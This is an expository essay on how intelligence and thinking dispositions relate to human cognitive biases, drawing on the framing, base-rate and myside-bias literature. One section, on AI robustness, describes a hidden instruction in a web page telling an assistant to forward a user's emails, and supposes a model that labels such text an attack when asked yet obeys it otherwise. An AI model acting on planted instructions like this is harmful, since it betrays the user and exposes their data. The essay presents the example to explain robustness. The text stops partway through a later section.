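# Intelligence and resistance to bias: what the human evidence implies for AI robustness

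## Intelligence, rationality and thinking dispositions

In *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich and West (2014) report that people who score high on intelligence tests do little or no better than anyone else on a number of tasks that tempt people towards a biased answer. They dispute the common view that a high score is a mark of good thinking. Their findings raise the question of whether language models, which keep improving on tests of knowledge and reasoning, will also become harder to trick, as many people expect. Answering it requires looking first at the human evidence, which depends on a handful of terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech.

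### Intelligence

The scientific notion of intelligence starts from a pattern in test scores that Charles Spearman described in 1904. When a large group of people takes a varied set of mental tests, such as defining words, completing visual patterns and repeating digits backwards, those who do well on one tend to do well on the others. Almost all such tests correlate positively, and statisticians can summarise what they have in common as a single factor, g, which is also called "intelligence" or "cognitive ability". According to *Genetics and intelligence differences*, g accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in scores when people of widely differing ability take a diverse set of tests. The rest is specific to particular tests or groups of tests, or is noise.

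This definition can look circular, but it doesn't much matter which tests one picks. Factors from wholly different sets of tests correlate highly with one another, so they seem to track the same differences between people. Cynics have long quoted Edwin Boring's 1923 line that "Intelligence is what the tests test", but *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* points out that he meant it only as a starting point.

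Psychologists disagree about what g is. *The Role of Non-Cognitive Factors in the SAT Remains Unclear* describes process overlap theory, which holds that there is no general ability. According to the theory, different tests draw on overlapping sets of mental processes, especially attention and working memory, and this overlap is enough to produce the correlations between scores. The dispute doesn't matter much for research on bias, because the studies use test scores and don't depend on what produces them.

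Those studies seldom use a full IQ test because it takes a long time to give. Researchers instead use a vocabulary test, a reasoning test such as Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people choose the piece that completes a visual pattern, or, for American students, scores on the SAT, the college admissions exam. The SAT is a better substitute than its reputation suggests. In a sample of 917 people, Frey and Detterman found a correlation of 0.82 between SAT scores and g (general cognitive ability), as estimated from a military aptitude battery. *Using Standardized Test Scores to Include General Cognitive Ability in Education Research* cites that figure against the claim that the SAT measures little beyond family wealth.

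### Rationality, and how a task turns it into a score

In this literature, rationality covers both belief and action. Epistemic rationality means holding beliefs that fit the available evidence. Instrumental rationality means choosing the actions that best serve one's goals, given one's beliefs. In *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, Stanovich and Toplak (2023) set a stricter standard for epistemic rationality, requiring that beliefs be true. Fit with the evidence is easier to apply to a person, though, because a juror who carefully weighs forged documents can still form a false belief.

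IQ tests assess neither kind directly. Psychologists measure both with tasks from the heuristics-and-biases programme, a line of experiments that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began in the early 1970s to show how human judgement departs from the rules of probability and consistent choice.

In a framing problem, for example, a researcher might ask people to rate, from 1 to 6, how strongly they support a new operation. One version of the question gives the survival rate (90 in every 100 patients) and the other gives the death rate (10 in every 100). The facts are identical, so someone with stable goals should give the same rating twice. If the same person answers both versions, with other questions in between, their framing score is the gap between the two ratings. A 5 followed by a 3 gives a score of 2. The researcher doesn't have to decide whether the operation is a good idea, because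 the inconsistency is itself the error. Stanovich and Toplak call this the axiomatic approach to rationality, which measures only whether choices and judgements are consistent with one another.

Often, however, each person sees only one version and the researcher compares the averages of two groups, so no individual has a framing score. To study the role of intelligence, researchers then test whether the gap between the groups is smaller among people with high test scores. The design matters because only people who see both versions have a chance to notice that the two are equivalent. Stanovich and West claim that framing effects and several other classic biases are "quite independent of intelligence", but they limit this claim to studies that give each person a single version.

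Epistemic tasks usually have a correct answer to score against. Stanovich and West give the example of a virus that infects 1 person in 1,000. A test detects every infection but also comes back positive for 5 per cent of healthy people. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, how likely are they to have the virus? The most common answer is 95 per cent. The correct answer is about 1 in 51, or 2 per cent, because among 1,000 people there will be one true case and about 50 false positives (5 per cent of the other 999). People who answer 95 per cent have neglected the base rate, which is how common the virus is in the population.

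IQ items come with instructions meant to remove ambiguity, and they contain no especially tempting wrong answer. Heuristics-and-biases tasks like these include one by design, and the person has to notice that a rule of probability or consistency applies. Stanovich and Toplak conclude that such tasks capture, in a way that IQ tests don't, the propensity to use a skill. For example, many people could do the arithmetic of the virus problem if someone told them to count the false alarms, but fewer think of doing it on their own.

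### Ability and disposition

Evans (2008) distinguishes measures of cognitive capacity, which concern what people are able to do, from measures of thinking style, which concern what they are inclined to do. These inclinations are usually called thinking dispositions. Examples include gathering information before making up one's mind, thinking at length before answering, and matching the strength of an opinion to the strength of the evidence. Someone may be able to check a first answer but rarely do so.

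More ability is always better for the task in hand, but a disposition can be too strong. Someone who never stops gathering information, for example, will never reach a decision. Stanovich and Toplak therefore treat dispositions as supports for rational thinking, not as direct measures of it. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, place ability and disposition at separate levels of a three-part model of the mind. They expect correct answers more often from people who are "better able" or "better motivated" to find them.

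Actively open-minded thinking (AOT), a concept Jonathan Baron introduced, is the disposition to seek and weigh evidence against one's current view. It is one of two dispositions that come up repeatedly in the research. Researchers nearly always measure it by questionnaire. One of the 13 items in Stanovich and Toplak's recommended scale is "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness", which people rate on six points from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly". This item is reverse-scored, so disagreement earns a higher AOT score.

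Need for cognition is the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. John Cacioppo and Richard Petty published a scale for it in 1982. The statement "I enjoy working on 'mind-twister'-type puzzles", from a general personality inventory, illustrates the trait. Stanovich and Toplak once included this statement in their actively open-minded thinking (AOT) scale, but dropped it because they judged that it had more to do with need for cognition. A person could be high in one trait and low in the other, for example by enjoying chess problems but never reconsidering their political opinions.

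The AOT questionnaire seems to predict rational thinking beyond what cognitive ability alone predicts. Stanovich and Toplak compared scores on an earlier 30-item version with performance on the 20 subtests of their Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, which cover probabilistic reasoning, overconfidence and much else. AOT scores correlated with all 20 subtests and predicted performance on 17 of them over and above cognitive ability, which is a strong result for a self-report questionnaire that takes a few minutes.

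Actively open-minded thinking (AOT) is still measured by self-report, and small changes in wording can change the results considerably. Several items in older AOT scales asked whether people should revise a "belief" in response to evidence. Stanovich and Toplak suspected that religious respondents took the word to mean their faith, while secular respondents thought of something easier to give up. When another team replaced "belief" with "opinion", the correlation between AOT and religious belief went from −0.42 to −0.20. AOT also does not predict who avoids myside bias, the tendency to handle evidence in a way that favours one's own prior opinion, even though avoiding this bias is close to the definition of the trait. Ball and Richardson (2025), in *Metareasoning*, still describe this as a mystery that needs research.

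### Reading a correlation, and what counts as a dissociation

Most claims about intelligence and bias are about correlations. A correlation, written r, ranges from −1 to +1. At 0, a person's score on one measure doesn't help predict their score on the other by a straight-line rule, while at +1 it predicts it exactly. The square of r is the share of variance (the spread of scores between people) that the two measures have in common. Researchers say that one measure "explains" that share of the other, using the word in a statistical sense that doesn't imply causation.

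If IQ has a correlation of 0.30 with resistance to some bias, it explains 9 per cent of the variance in resistance (0.30 squared is 0.09). The other 91 per cent comes from everything else, including noise in the tests. A person with an IQ of 115, one standard deviation above average, should on average be 0.3 standard deviations above the mean in resistance, which is roughly the 62nd percentile. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and two people are picked at random, the one with the higher IQ will also be the more resistant about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For the SAT and g, which have a correlation of 0.82, the person who scores higher on one will also score higher on the other about 81 per cent of the time.

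A dissociation is a low or zero correlation between two traits that one would expect to go together. Stanovich and West use the term for results of different sizes. In their university samples, myside bias is "virtually independent" of intelligence, which is a clear dissociation. For a range of probabilistic and scientific reasoning tasks, they put the correlations with intelligence at roughly 0.20 to 0.35, or 4 to 12 per cent of the variance, which is at most a partial dissociation. Stanovich and West stress how much intelligence fails to explain, while Burgoyne et al. (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, stress that measures of rationality correlate positively and significantly with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning. These statements are compatible, because a correlation can be statistically significant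 (unlikely to be a fluke of sampling) and still be small.

Some findings sound like dissociations between intelligence and rationality but do not show one. If many intelligent people fall for a bias, that shows only that the bias is common. Suppose 60 per cent of high scorers on an intelligence test and 90 per cent of low scorers get a task wrong, with equal numbers in each group. Most of the high scorers fail, yet the correlation between group and success is about 0.35, at the top of Stanovich and West's range. A correlation below 1 does not show a dissociation either. *Intelligence and Rationality* (2019) describes differences in the two traits as "less than perfectly correlated", which is surely right, but this is true of any two psychological tests, including two IQ tests. Even a low correlation can mislead, because measurement error and samples with a narrow range of ability both tend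 to pull correlations towards zero.

### Capability, robustness and trained disposition

For AI models, capability means how well a model scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and task completion, just as intelligence in people is in the first instance a matter of test scores. Robustness is how far a model keeps to its intended behaviour when an input is built to mislead it. For example, if a user asks an AI assistant to summarise a web page in which someone has hidden a line telling the assistant to forward the user's emails, a robust model summarises the page without forwarding the emails. A trained disposition is a tendency that a developer deliberately trains into a model, such as ignoring instructions found in untrusted text. A model could in principle label the hidden line as an attack whenever a user asks about it, but still act on it when nobody asks. This would parallel Evans's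 gap between what people can do and what they are inclined to do.

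## Why intelligence predicts some biases and not others

Intelligence correlates modestly with some biases and hardly at all with others. Keith Stanovich explains the difference with a three-part model of the mind, in which intelligence tests mainly measure one part, and a set of conditions people have to meet to avoid a biased answer. Intelligence helps much more with some conditions than with others, so how well it predicts a bias depends on which condition people usually fail.

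### The three-part model

The model extends dual-process theory, which sorts thinking into two types. Type 1 processes, such as most adults' reading of a road sign, start automatically and put little load on working memory, the limited store in which people hold information while they use it. Type 2 processes, such as working out the tip on a restaurant bill, need working memory. Evans and Stanovich define the types by this difference rather than by speed, though Type 1 processes are usually faster.

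Stanovich calls Type 1 processes the autonomous mind and divides Type 2 thinking into the algorithmic mind and the reflective mind. The algorithmic mind is a person's computing power, which includes how much they can keep in mind at once and how well they can hold back a response. It also includes decoupling, which means setting one's own beliefs aside while reasoning about a supposition or judging an argument. The reflective mind covers a person's goals and thinking dispositions, which affect whether they start checking an answer.

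Suppose an accountant reads a friend's business plan. Her warm first impression comes from the autonomous mind. Her ability to find the flaw in the sales forecast depends on her algorithmic mind and her knowledge of forecasts. Whether she looks for a flaw in a friend's plan depends on her reflective mind.

Intelligence tests measure the algorithmic mind. They reveal little about the reflective mind because the instructions do its work by setting the goal, asking for full effort and making it obvious that every item needs thought. *Intelligence and Rationality* therefore attributes the imperfect correlation between intelligence and rationality to their different locations in the model.

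### Three conditions for avoiding a bias

In *Overcoming Miserly Processing*, Stanovich lists what a person needs to get a heuristics-and-biases task right. They must have learned the relevant rule, notice that their first response needs overriding, and sustain the override until they have a better answer. He calls the learned rules and strategies "mindware".

Ability affects the first condition indirectly. People with high test scores tend to learn more from the same schooling, so more of them will know how false positives affect a medical test. But people can't apply a rule they have never come across, however intelligent they are. Stanovich and West add that some of what people learn, such as astrology, interferes with good reasoning. If a rule is so simple that everyone knows it, intelligence can't predict who knows it.

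Stanovich expects cognitive ability to help least with noticing that an intuitive answer may be wrong. Many students at elite universities fail the bat-and-ball problem, a price puzzle with a tempting wrong answer. They know the arithmetic and can do it, but they accept the first answer that comes to mind. Whether people notice also depends on the task, since some tasks make the conflict between two answers obvious and others give no sign of it.

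Ability should matter most for sustaining the override. Someone reasoning through a chain of premises they believe are false has to suppress what they know until they finish, which uses working memory. But when the better answer is only one easy step away, almost everyone has enough capacity to reach it.

A made-up example shows how strongly the second condition can hide the effect of the other two. Suppose that 90 per cent of high scorers and 60 per cent of low scorers know a rule. Of those who know it and notice that it applies, 95 per cent of high scorers and 80 per cent of low scorers complete the override. If only 10 per cent of each group notices, 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.95, or about 9 per cent, of high scorers get the task right, compared with about 5 per cent of low scorers. With groups of equal size, the correlation between group and success is only about 0.08. If the task is reworded so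 that 80 per cent of each group notices, success rises to 68 per cent among high scorers and 38 per cent among low scorers. The correlation rises to 0.30, even though nobody's intelligence or knowledge has changed.

The three conditions are less separate than this multiplication implies. Stanovich points out that people who have practised a rule very thoroughly are also more likely to notice when it applies.

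### The biases that ability does and doesn't predict

The main evidence comes from Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*. In seven studies they found 11 biases or groups of biases that didn't correlate with cognitive ability, and in a further experiment they found four that did. The table lists the four correlated biases and six of the best-known uncorrelated ones.

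| Bias | What people tend to do | Related to ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Let an arbitrary number pull their estimate towards it | No |
| Framing | Change their preference when someone rewords the same facts | No |
| Conjunction effect | Judge "A and B" to be more likely than A alone | No |
| Base-rate neglect | Ignore how common something is | No |
| Outcome bias | Rate a decision by its result, even if the result was luck | No |
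| Sunk cost | Persist with something because they have already paid for it | No |
| Belief bias | Accept a bad argument because its conclusion is believable | Yes |
| Denominator neglect | Prefer 8 chances in 100 to 1 chance in 10 | Yes |
| Probability matching | Predict a 70 per cent outcome only 70 per cent of the time | Yes |
| Matching bias | Check the cases that a rule mentions, not those that could break it | Yes |

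Probability matching is a mistake because always predicting the more likely outcome does better. If a light is red on a random 70 per cent of trials and green on the rest, someone who always guesses red is right 70 per cent of the time. Someone who matches the probabilities, guessing red on 70 per cent of trials and green on 30 per cent, is right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 plus 0.3 × 0.3).

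People show matching bias in the selection task. A typical version has four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, showing A, K, 4 and 7. People have to say which cards they would turn over to test the rule that every card with an A has a 4 on its back. Many choose the A and the 4, the two symbols in the rule. The right choice is the A and the 7, because only a card with an A and a number other than 4 would break the rule.

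Even where ability is related to a bias, the relationship is modest. Stanovich and West later reported correlations of 0.20 to 0.35 for denominator neglect and other reasoning tasks. At those correlations, the more able of two randomly chosen people will also be more resistant to the bias only about 56 to 61 per cent of the time.

The participants were students at a moderately selective state university. In a passage quoted in the comments on lukeprog's *Table of cognitive tasks that do and do not show correlations* (2011), Stanovich and West put the students' average SAT score at about 0.60 standard deviations above the national mean. The spread of their scores was only 55 to 70 per cent of the national spread. This probably lowered the correlations, but it can't by itself explain why ability was related to some biases and not others.

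The related tasks mostly make the conflict easy to see. In a denominator-neglect task, for example, people see both sets of odds side by side. In a belief-bias task, the instructions tell them to assume the premises are true and judge only whether the conclusion follows. Most people then know there is something to override, so differences in knowledge and capacity can affect their scores. With the classic biases on the unrelated list, the conflict is much harder to notice, largely because of how researchers run the experiments.

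### One framing problem, two designs

As with the question about the operation, researchers can show each participant one version of a problem (a between-subjects design) or both (a within-subjects design). Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 disease problem, whose wording Mandel and Kapler (2018) reproduce in *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility*, shows the difference most clearly. A disease will probably kill 600 people, and participants choose between two programmes. In the positive version, the first programme will save 200 people for certain, and the second has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the negative version, 400 people will die for certain under the first programme, and under the second there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. The choice is the same in both versions, because saving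 200 of the 600 means that 400 die.

Tversky and Kahneman used a between-subjects design, so each participant read only one version. In the positive version 72 per cent chose the certain option, but in the negative version only 22 per cent did. The gap of 50 percentage points shows that the wording changed many people's choices, but not which people were affected. A participant who read the positive version and chose the certain option may have been swayed by the word "saved", or may dislike gambling with lives and would have chosen the same way in either version.

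This participant surely meets two of the three conditions, since she accepts the rule that the same facts deserve the same choice and can do the one subtraction that turns 200 saved into 400 dead. The third condition is noticing the problem, and for that she would have to think of the other version herself, which nothing in the question prompts her to do. The model therefore implies that the gap should be about as large among people with high test scores as among people with low ones.

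If a participant sees both versions, with some unrelated questions in between, she may remember the 600 people and the certain option and realise that she has seen this choice before. The repetition is a hint that the researcher is testing consistency. A better memory and quicker arithmetic now help her, so ability can affect her answers.

LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) tried both designs, though they measured need for cognition (the enjoyment of effortful thinking) rather than intelligence. In their first study, each participant saw one version of several problems, and half had to justify their choices. Framing effects were substantial, and neither having to give reasons nor a high need for cognition reduced them. In the second study, participants saw both versions. Need for cognition was again unrelated to how they answered the first version, but those who scored high on it were more consistent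 across the two.

More thought therefore made people consistent only when they had an earlier answer to match. This is good evidence that the second version acts as a cue. It also shows that consistency can overstate resistance to framing, because a person whose first answer depended on the wording can remember it, repeat it, and get a perfect score.

Studies of ability show a similar but less consistent pattern. *Working memory capacity and the risky-choice framing effect*, a preregistered replication, reviews earlier studies of this kind of problem. Some linked higher cognitive capacity to weaker framing effects, and others found no link. Every study that found a link used a within-subjects design, in which each person sees both versions of the problem. But some within-subjects studies produced mixed results, and at least one found no significant link. Ability therefore seems to matter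 only when people see both versions, and even then not always.

The same distinction helps explain why studies link some base-rate problems to intelligence and not others. Stanovich and West list base-rate neglect among the biases that are independent of intelligence in between-subjects designs, but they list Bayesian reasoning, which also requires people to use base rates, among the tasks that correlate with intelligence. In a between-subjects test, one group might read that 30 of 100 people in a sample are engineers and another group that 70 are, and the researcher compares the two groups' average estimates, so no participant sees the base rate change. In a problem like the virus test in the previous section, the base rate and the error rate appear together, and the question plainly calls for a calculation.

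### Prediction or redescription?

Stanovich and West present their framework as a way to predict when ability will correlate with a bias. But the framework appeared together with the results for the biases in their 2008 paper, so its fit with those results is weak evidence for it. With 11 biases in one group and four in the other, a theorist could easily find some difference between the groups after seeing the results.

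The three conditions make this worse because they can be made to fit either result. If intelligence is unrelated to the sunk cost effect, a researcher can say that too few people noticed the error. If a later study finds a correlation, the researcher can say that its participants did notice, and that the more intelligent ones were better at sustaining the override. These explanations sound reasonable, but they have little support unless the researcher has measured noticing separately from success on the task.

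Belief bias and myside bias together pose a problem for the model. Avoiding either one requires people to set their own views aside, which is the decoupling that the algorithmic mind is supposed to supply. Yet belief bias is related to ability, while Stanovich et al. (2013) report that myside bias shows very little relation to it. The model can accommodate this difference because people are explicitly told to ignore their beliefs in belief-bias tasks, but usually not in myside tasks. However, a prediction based only on the need for decoupling would have been wrong for one of the two biases.

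Another possible explanation for a low correlation is that the supposed error is not an error. Stanovich and West (1999), in *Discrepancies Between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making*, examined the principle that the better people understand a sound rule, the more they follow it. If so, abler and more reflective people should give the textbook answer more often, and if they don't, that answer may rest on the wrong rule. The principle held for some biases but not for noncausal base-rate problems, in which the statistic has no causal bearing on the case. An example is the share of a city's taxis that are green, when the question is whether a green taxi caused a particular accident. A zero correlation there could mean that hardly anyone noticed the base rate's relevance or that many able people considered it and thought it irrelevant, and the correlation alone can't show which.

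Still, the model makes one testable prediction, that giving people a cue should make ability matter more. The framing studies mostly support it. Measuring the conditions separately would be a stricter test, and Jackson, Kleitman and colleagues (2016) took a step towards this in *Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds Explain Individual Differences*. Alongside ability, they measured how confident people tend to be in their answers and how much confidence they require before acting on one. Someone who doubts an answer, or who sets a high bar for acting on it, has more reason to check it. All three measures helped to explain performance on bias tasks, which fits the view that ability is only part of what people need to avoid bias.

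### When the right answer comes first

In the model so far, the biased answer comes to everyone first, and abler people are better at replacing it. *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?* (Thompson, Pennycook and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption and found that it is often wrong. For many able people, the logical or statistical answer seems to come to mind first.

Their method resembles the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in. If the word is "red" and the ink is blue, people slow down because they read the word whether they want to or not. This interference shows which response is more automatic, and Thompson and colleagues looked for the same effect in reasoning.

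In the first experiment, 112 students at the University of Saskatchewan judged 64 short arguments. On half of the trials they judged whether the conclusion followed logically, and on the other half whether it was believable. For example, if all cars are blurbs and all blurbs are cheap, it follows that all cars are cheap, but that conclusion isn't believable. If belief always comes first, judging believability should be easy for everyone, and the logic of the argument shouldn't interfere.

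When logic and belief conflicted, the students in the lowest quarter for ability did better at judging belief than at judging logic, as the standard view implies. Students in the higher groups were accurate on both but did better at judging logic, and logic interfered with their judgements of belief more than belief interfered with their judgements of logic. Every group made more mistakes when logic and belief disagreed, so able students felt the conflict too.

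A second experiment, with 224 students, used base rates. For example, 995 of the 1,000 people in a study might be accountants and 5 street performers, and a person picked at random might be described as loud, colourful and good at juggling. The students estimated the probability that the person belonged to one of the groups, going by the statistics on some trials and by the description on others. Half of the students had to answer within five seconds, a limit meant to prevent deliberate reasoning.

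The same crossover appeared, including when Thompson and colleagues separately analysed the students with the deadline. Time pressure slightly lowered performance overall, but didn't particularly harm performance on problems with a conflict. Able students were also relatively less confident when they had to base their answers on the description. These results suggest that part of the advantage of higher ability arises before any deliberate override begins.

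A defender of Stanovich's model could reply that the five-second deadline was less strict than it sounds, because the students had already seen the parts of each problem for 15 seconds in total. They didn't yet know which kind of answer they would have to give, but they had time to think about both. They also missed the deadline on 27 per cent of trials, and when Thompson and colleagues included those late answers, the result for the deadline group alone was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.059).

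The measure of ability also matters. Thompson and colleagues averaged scores from an intelligence test, a numeracy test, a test of cognitive reflection (resisting a tempting wrong answer) and a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking. This was reasonable for their purposes because the four scores were correlated, but it meant that the students who counted as more able were also the more reflective ones. The experiments therefore can't separate the algorithmic mind from the reflective mind, which is the most important distinction in Stanovich's model.

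Evans and Stanovich had already rejected the idea that intuition always produces the biased answer and deliberation the correct one. They define a response as Type 1, or intuitive, if it needs little working memory, and a correct answer can meet that definition. Thompson and colleagues, who include Evans, accept that able people may have practised simple logic and probability until these became automatic, and that greater cognitive capacity may have helped them learn these skills. On this account, ability still matters, but much of its effect comes years before the experiment, when people learn the rules.

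I find this reply persuasive for simple problems, but it does change the model.

On the older account, ability matters most for sustaining the override of an intuitive answer, but many able people may have had little to override on these tasks. Thompson and colleagues expect that account to hold for harder problems, such as comparing two ratios or following an argument with several interpretations, where even able people are unlikely to see the answer at once. If they are right, ability should predict first answers on easy problems, but on hard ones it should mainly predict how much answers improve with time to think.

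## Myside bias

Myside bias is the tendency to evaluate, produce or test evidence in a way that favours one's own prior opinion. The people who attempted the problems in the previous section had no reason to want one answer to be right, but in everyday life people often weigh evidence on questions where they already have an opinion, such as whether to legalise euthanasia. According to *The Elusive Search for Individual Differences in Myside Thinking* (2022), people in all demographic groups show this bias. In most studies, people with high intelligence test scores show as much myside bias as anyone else.

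### Belief bias and confirmation bias

*Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts* (Ban, Mahmud and Osman, 2026) uses "myside bias" for cases in which a person's own stance on an issue affects their reasoning about it. Confirmation bias is broader and covers any tendency to favour evidence that fits a hypothesis, including one the person doesn't care about. For example, a mechanic who suspects a flat battery and checks nothing else shows confirmation bias, even if he doesn't care which part is at fault.

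Belief bias means mistaking a plausible conclusion for a valid one. Stanovich and Toplak's example is the argument that all living things need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are living things. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since the same reasoning would prove that steam engines, which also need water, are living things. People who accept the argument are relying on what they know about roses, not defending a position.

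Stanovich and Toplak link the difference to two kinds of belief. Belief bias involves testable beliefs, which observation or expert knowledge can settle, such as the belief that health care is the second-largest item in the US federal budget. Myside bias involves distal beliefs, such as the belief that Americans spend too much on health care. Facts can strengthen or weaken a distal belief but can't verify it. Many distal beliefs express people's values, and people hold them as convictions, feeling strongly about them and staking some of their self-image on them. You would accept a report that roses on a distant planet were always brown, but if you heard that everyone there thought left-handed people morally inferior, you would probably want to argue against that view.

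Belief bias and myside bias can overlap. In his 2020 Quillette essay *The Bias that Divides Us*, Stanovich describes logic problems with political conclusions. Liberals find it easier than conservatives to recognize that an argument is valid when it ends with "therefore, marijuana should be legal". These problems use the usual format for testing belief bias, but the belief that interferes is a conviction, as in myside bias.

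### How researchers measure it

In 1985 David Perkins reported an early sign that intelligence might not protect people from myside bias. When he asked people to produce arguments about an issue, the more intelligent ones tended to produce more in total, but intelligence was much less closely related to the number they produced against their own position.

Toplak and Stanovich (2003) used the same kind of task. For one issue, participants read that a university education cost $12,000 a year, of which students paid about $3,500 and taxpayers the rest. They then wrote arguments for and against making students pay the full cost. A participant who opposed the change and wrote five arguments against it and two in favour would have a bias score of three. Participants tended to write more arguments for their own side, but the size of this bias didn't correlate with cognitive ability.

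The number of arguments people give doesn't show how good those arguments are, so Sá and colleagues (2005) asked people to explain a social problem, such as why criminals reoffend, and to argue for and against their own theory. They scored the quality of the causal reasoning and found that people of high and low intelligence used a very similar mix of good and bad types of argument.

Klaczynski and his colleagues gave people descriptions of flawed experiments, some with conclusions the participants agreed with and some with conclusions they didn't. People criticised the experiments more harshly when they disagreed with the conclusions. Those with higher verbal ability wrote better criticisms of both kinds of experiment, but they were no less biased, because the gap between their criticisms of the two kinds was no smaller. For example, a less able person might find one flaw when they agree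 with the conclusion and two when they disagree, while a more able person might find three and four.

In another task, Stanovich and West asked participants to grade paragraphs in which students reasoned about abortion. *Myside bias*, which describes the scoring, lists four paragraphs: one with four anti-abortion arguments, one with four pro-abortion arguments, and two with an even mixture. For a participant who opposes abortion, the bias score is their grade for the all-anti paragraph minus their grade for the all-pro one. Experts had judged the arguments to be about equally good, so an impartial grader should score close to zero. Participants clearly favoured their own side, and more able participants did so just as much. The content and strength of participants' opinions on abortion did predict the bias.

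Each participant in this task graded paragraphs on both sides of the abortion debate. When people see both versions of a framing problem, they often notice that their answers should match, and more able people then show less bias. Seeing both abortion paragraphs doesn't prompt the same correction, because the paragraphs differ and may deserve different grades. This may be why Stanovich calls myside bias an outlier in his Quillette essay. He writes that biases such as framing and anchoring correlate with intelligence, although he and West had found no correlation when each participant saw only one version. They found no correlation for myside bias in either design.

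The bias also appears in beliefs that people bring to the laboratory. Stanovich and West (2007) found that smokers were less likely than others to acknowledge the harm done by second-hand smoke, and that heavier drinkers were less likely to acknowledge the health risks of alcohol. People who had voted for George W. Bush were more likely than John Kerry's voters to think that the invasion of Iraq had made Americans safer from terrorism. Stanovich and West measured the bias as the gap between two such groups and tested whether it was smaller among people with higher cognitive ability. In two experiments with 1,484 students and eight such comparisons, they found very little evidence that it was. Including later work, they examined 15 issues on which people's beliefs suited their own position, and the bias was not smaller in the higher-ability group on any of them.

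These gaps are weaker evidence of bias than the laboratory tasks, because the belief may have come before the habit. Someone who thinks second-hand smoke is harmless has less reason to give up smoking, and someone who thought the war had made Americans safer had a reason to vote for Bush. Most participants in these studies were university students, but their narrow range of ability can't fully explain the missing correlations, since several were zero rather than small.

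### The dangerous-car experiment

Stanovich and West avoided the problem of which came first by giving two groups the same facts about a car. One group read that a comprehensive study by the US Department of Transportation had found a particular German car eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and that the department was considering whether to recommend a ban on its sale. Participants then answered, on a six-point scale from "definitely yes" to "definitely no", whether the United States should ban the sale of the car and whether the car should be allowed on American streets like any other.

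The other group read that the Ford Explorer, an American car, posed the same danger, according to the same American study. This time the German transport department was considering the ban, and the questions were about sales and streets in Germany. The figures were real statistics for the Ford Explorer.

| | German car in the United States | Ford Explorer in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Would ban its sale | 78.4% | 51.4% |
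| Would not allow it on the streets | 73.7% | 39.2% |

Participants were much more willing to protect Americans from a German car than Germans from an American one. The gap was 27 percentage points on whether to ban the car and about 35 points on whether to allow it on the streets. Anyone who wants to ban a car because it is eight times as deadly to other people should want to ban it in either country.

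Participants above the median for intelligence were just as likely to show the bias as those below it. As in framing problems where each person sees only one version, nothing in the question prompted participants to imagine the countries swapped.

Patriotism is only one possible reason for the gap. The first group read about an unnamed car, while the second read about a popular model that many of them must have ridden in, so they may have doubted that it was so dangerous. Some may also have felt that Germany's traffic laws were none of their business. Distrust of foreign research can't explain the result, because the study was American in both versions.

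### Being told to set beliefs aside

Avoiding belief bias and avoiding myside bias both require decoupling, but cognitive ability predicts only belief bias. Stanovich and his colleagues attribute this difference to the instructions researchers give participants.

In a typical belief-bias task, the premises are that all things that are smoked are good for the health and that cigarettes are smoked. The conclusion is that cigarettes are good for the health. Participants are told that it is very important to assume the premises are true, even if they look false, and to decide only whether the conclusion follows. The correct answer is that it does.

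In the abortion task, participants grade the thinking of students who, they are told, tried to reason about the issue as a good reasoner would. Nobody tells them to keep their own views on abortion out of the grades. In the tuition fees task, the researchers ask for as many arguments as possible, both for and against. Most people therefore write something for the other side, but they don't know that the researchers will treat an imbalance as bias.

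People with more mental capacity are better at consistently ignoring their beliefs when explicitly warned to, but few people of any ability think of doing so without a warning. As in an intelligence test, the instructions specify what to do, so the reflective mind doesn't have to work it out. Most everyday reasoning is more like the abortion task, since few people are told to disregard their opinions unless they serve on a jury.

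This explanation is plausible, but the tasks it compares differ in subject matter as well as in instructions, and few people have convictions about logic puzzles. Stanovich and Toplak themselves suggest that belief bias is more closely related to ability because it involves testable beliefs. A better test would give two groups the same paragraphs about abortion and tell only one group to ignore their own views. If the instructions matter, ability should predict bias only in that group, whereas the warning should make little difference if convictions matter instead.

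### The puzzle about open-minded thinking

In the argument-writing studies, people who scored high on actively open-minded thinking (AOT) favoured their own side as much as people who scored low. Dogmatism and need for cognition didn't predict the bias either. AOT predicts performance on many other bias tasks, and it is supposed to be the inclination to set one's own opinions aside. If people fail because they don't think of doing this, those with high AOT scores should have been less biased.

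Political questions give the same result. In one study that Stanovich and Toplak review, liberals and conservatives with high AOT scores disagreed more about climate change than those with low scores. A later study didn't replicate that difference, but it found no sign that AOT brought the two sides closer. Conservatives score somewhat lower on AOT than liberals, but according to Stanovich's Quillette essay, Ditto and colleagues combined 41 experiments with more than 12,000 participants and found similar levels of partisan bias in both groups.

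Jonathan Baron suggests that the AOT questionnaire measures whether people endorse a standard of good thinking. They may follow that standard on most subjects but abandon it on the few they feel strongly about. Stanovich and Toplak similarly suggest that letting go of a conviction may take far more detachment than giving up a first guess about a probability problem, and that many myside tasks contain no cue that the first response is wrong.

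People who are very biased on one topic don't tend to be very biased on others, whereas some beliefs reliably produce more bias than others. If someone's bias about abortion is a poor guide to their bias about tuition fees, no general trait, including intelligence and AOT, can predict both well. The missing correlation may therefore mean that there is no general ability to resist myside bias, rather than that intelligent people lack one.

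### Three reasons for believing misinformation

In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) searched more widely for a trait that predicts myside bias. They measured 15 traits, including cognitive reflection (resisting a tempting wrong answer), AOT, intellectual humility, self-esteem, narcissism and the five main dimensions of personality. They preregistered both studies, fixing their hypotheses and analyses in advance.

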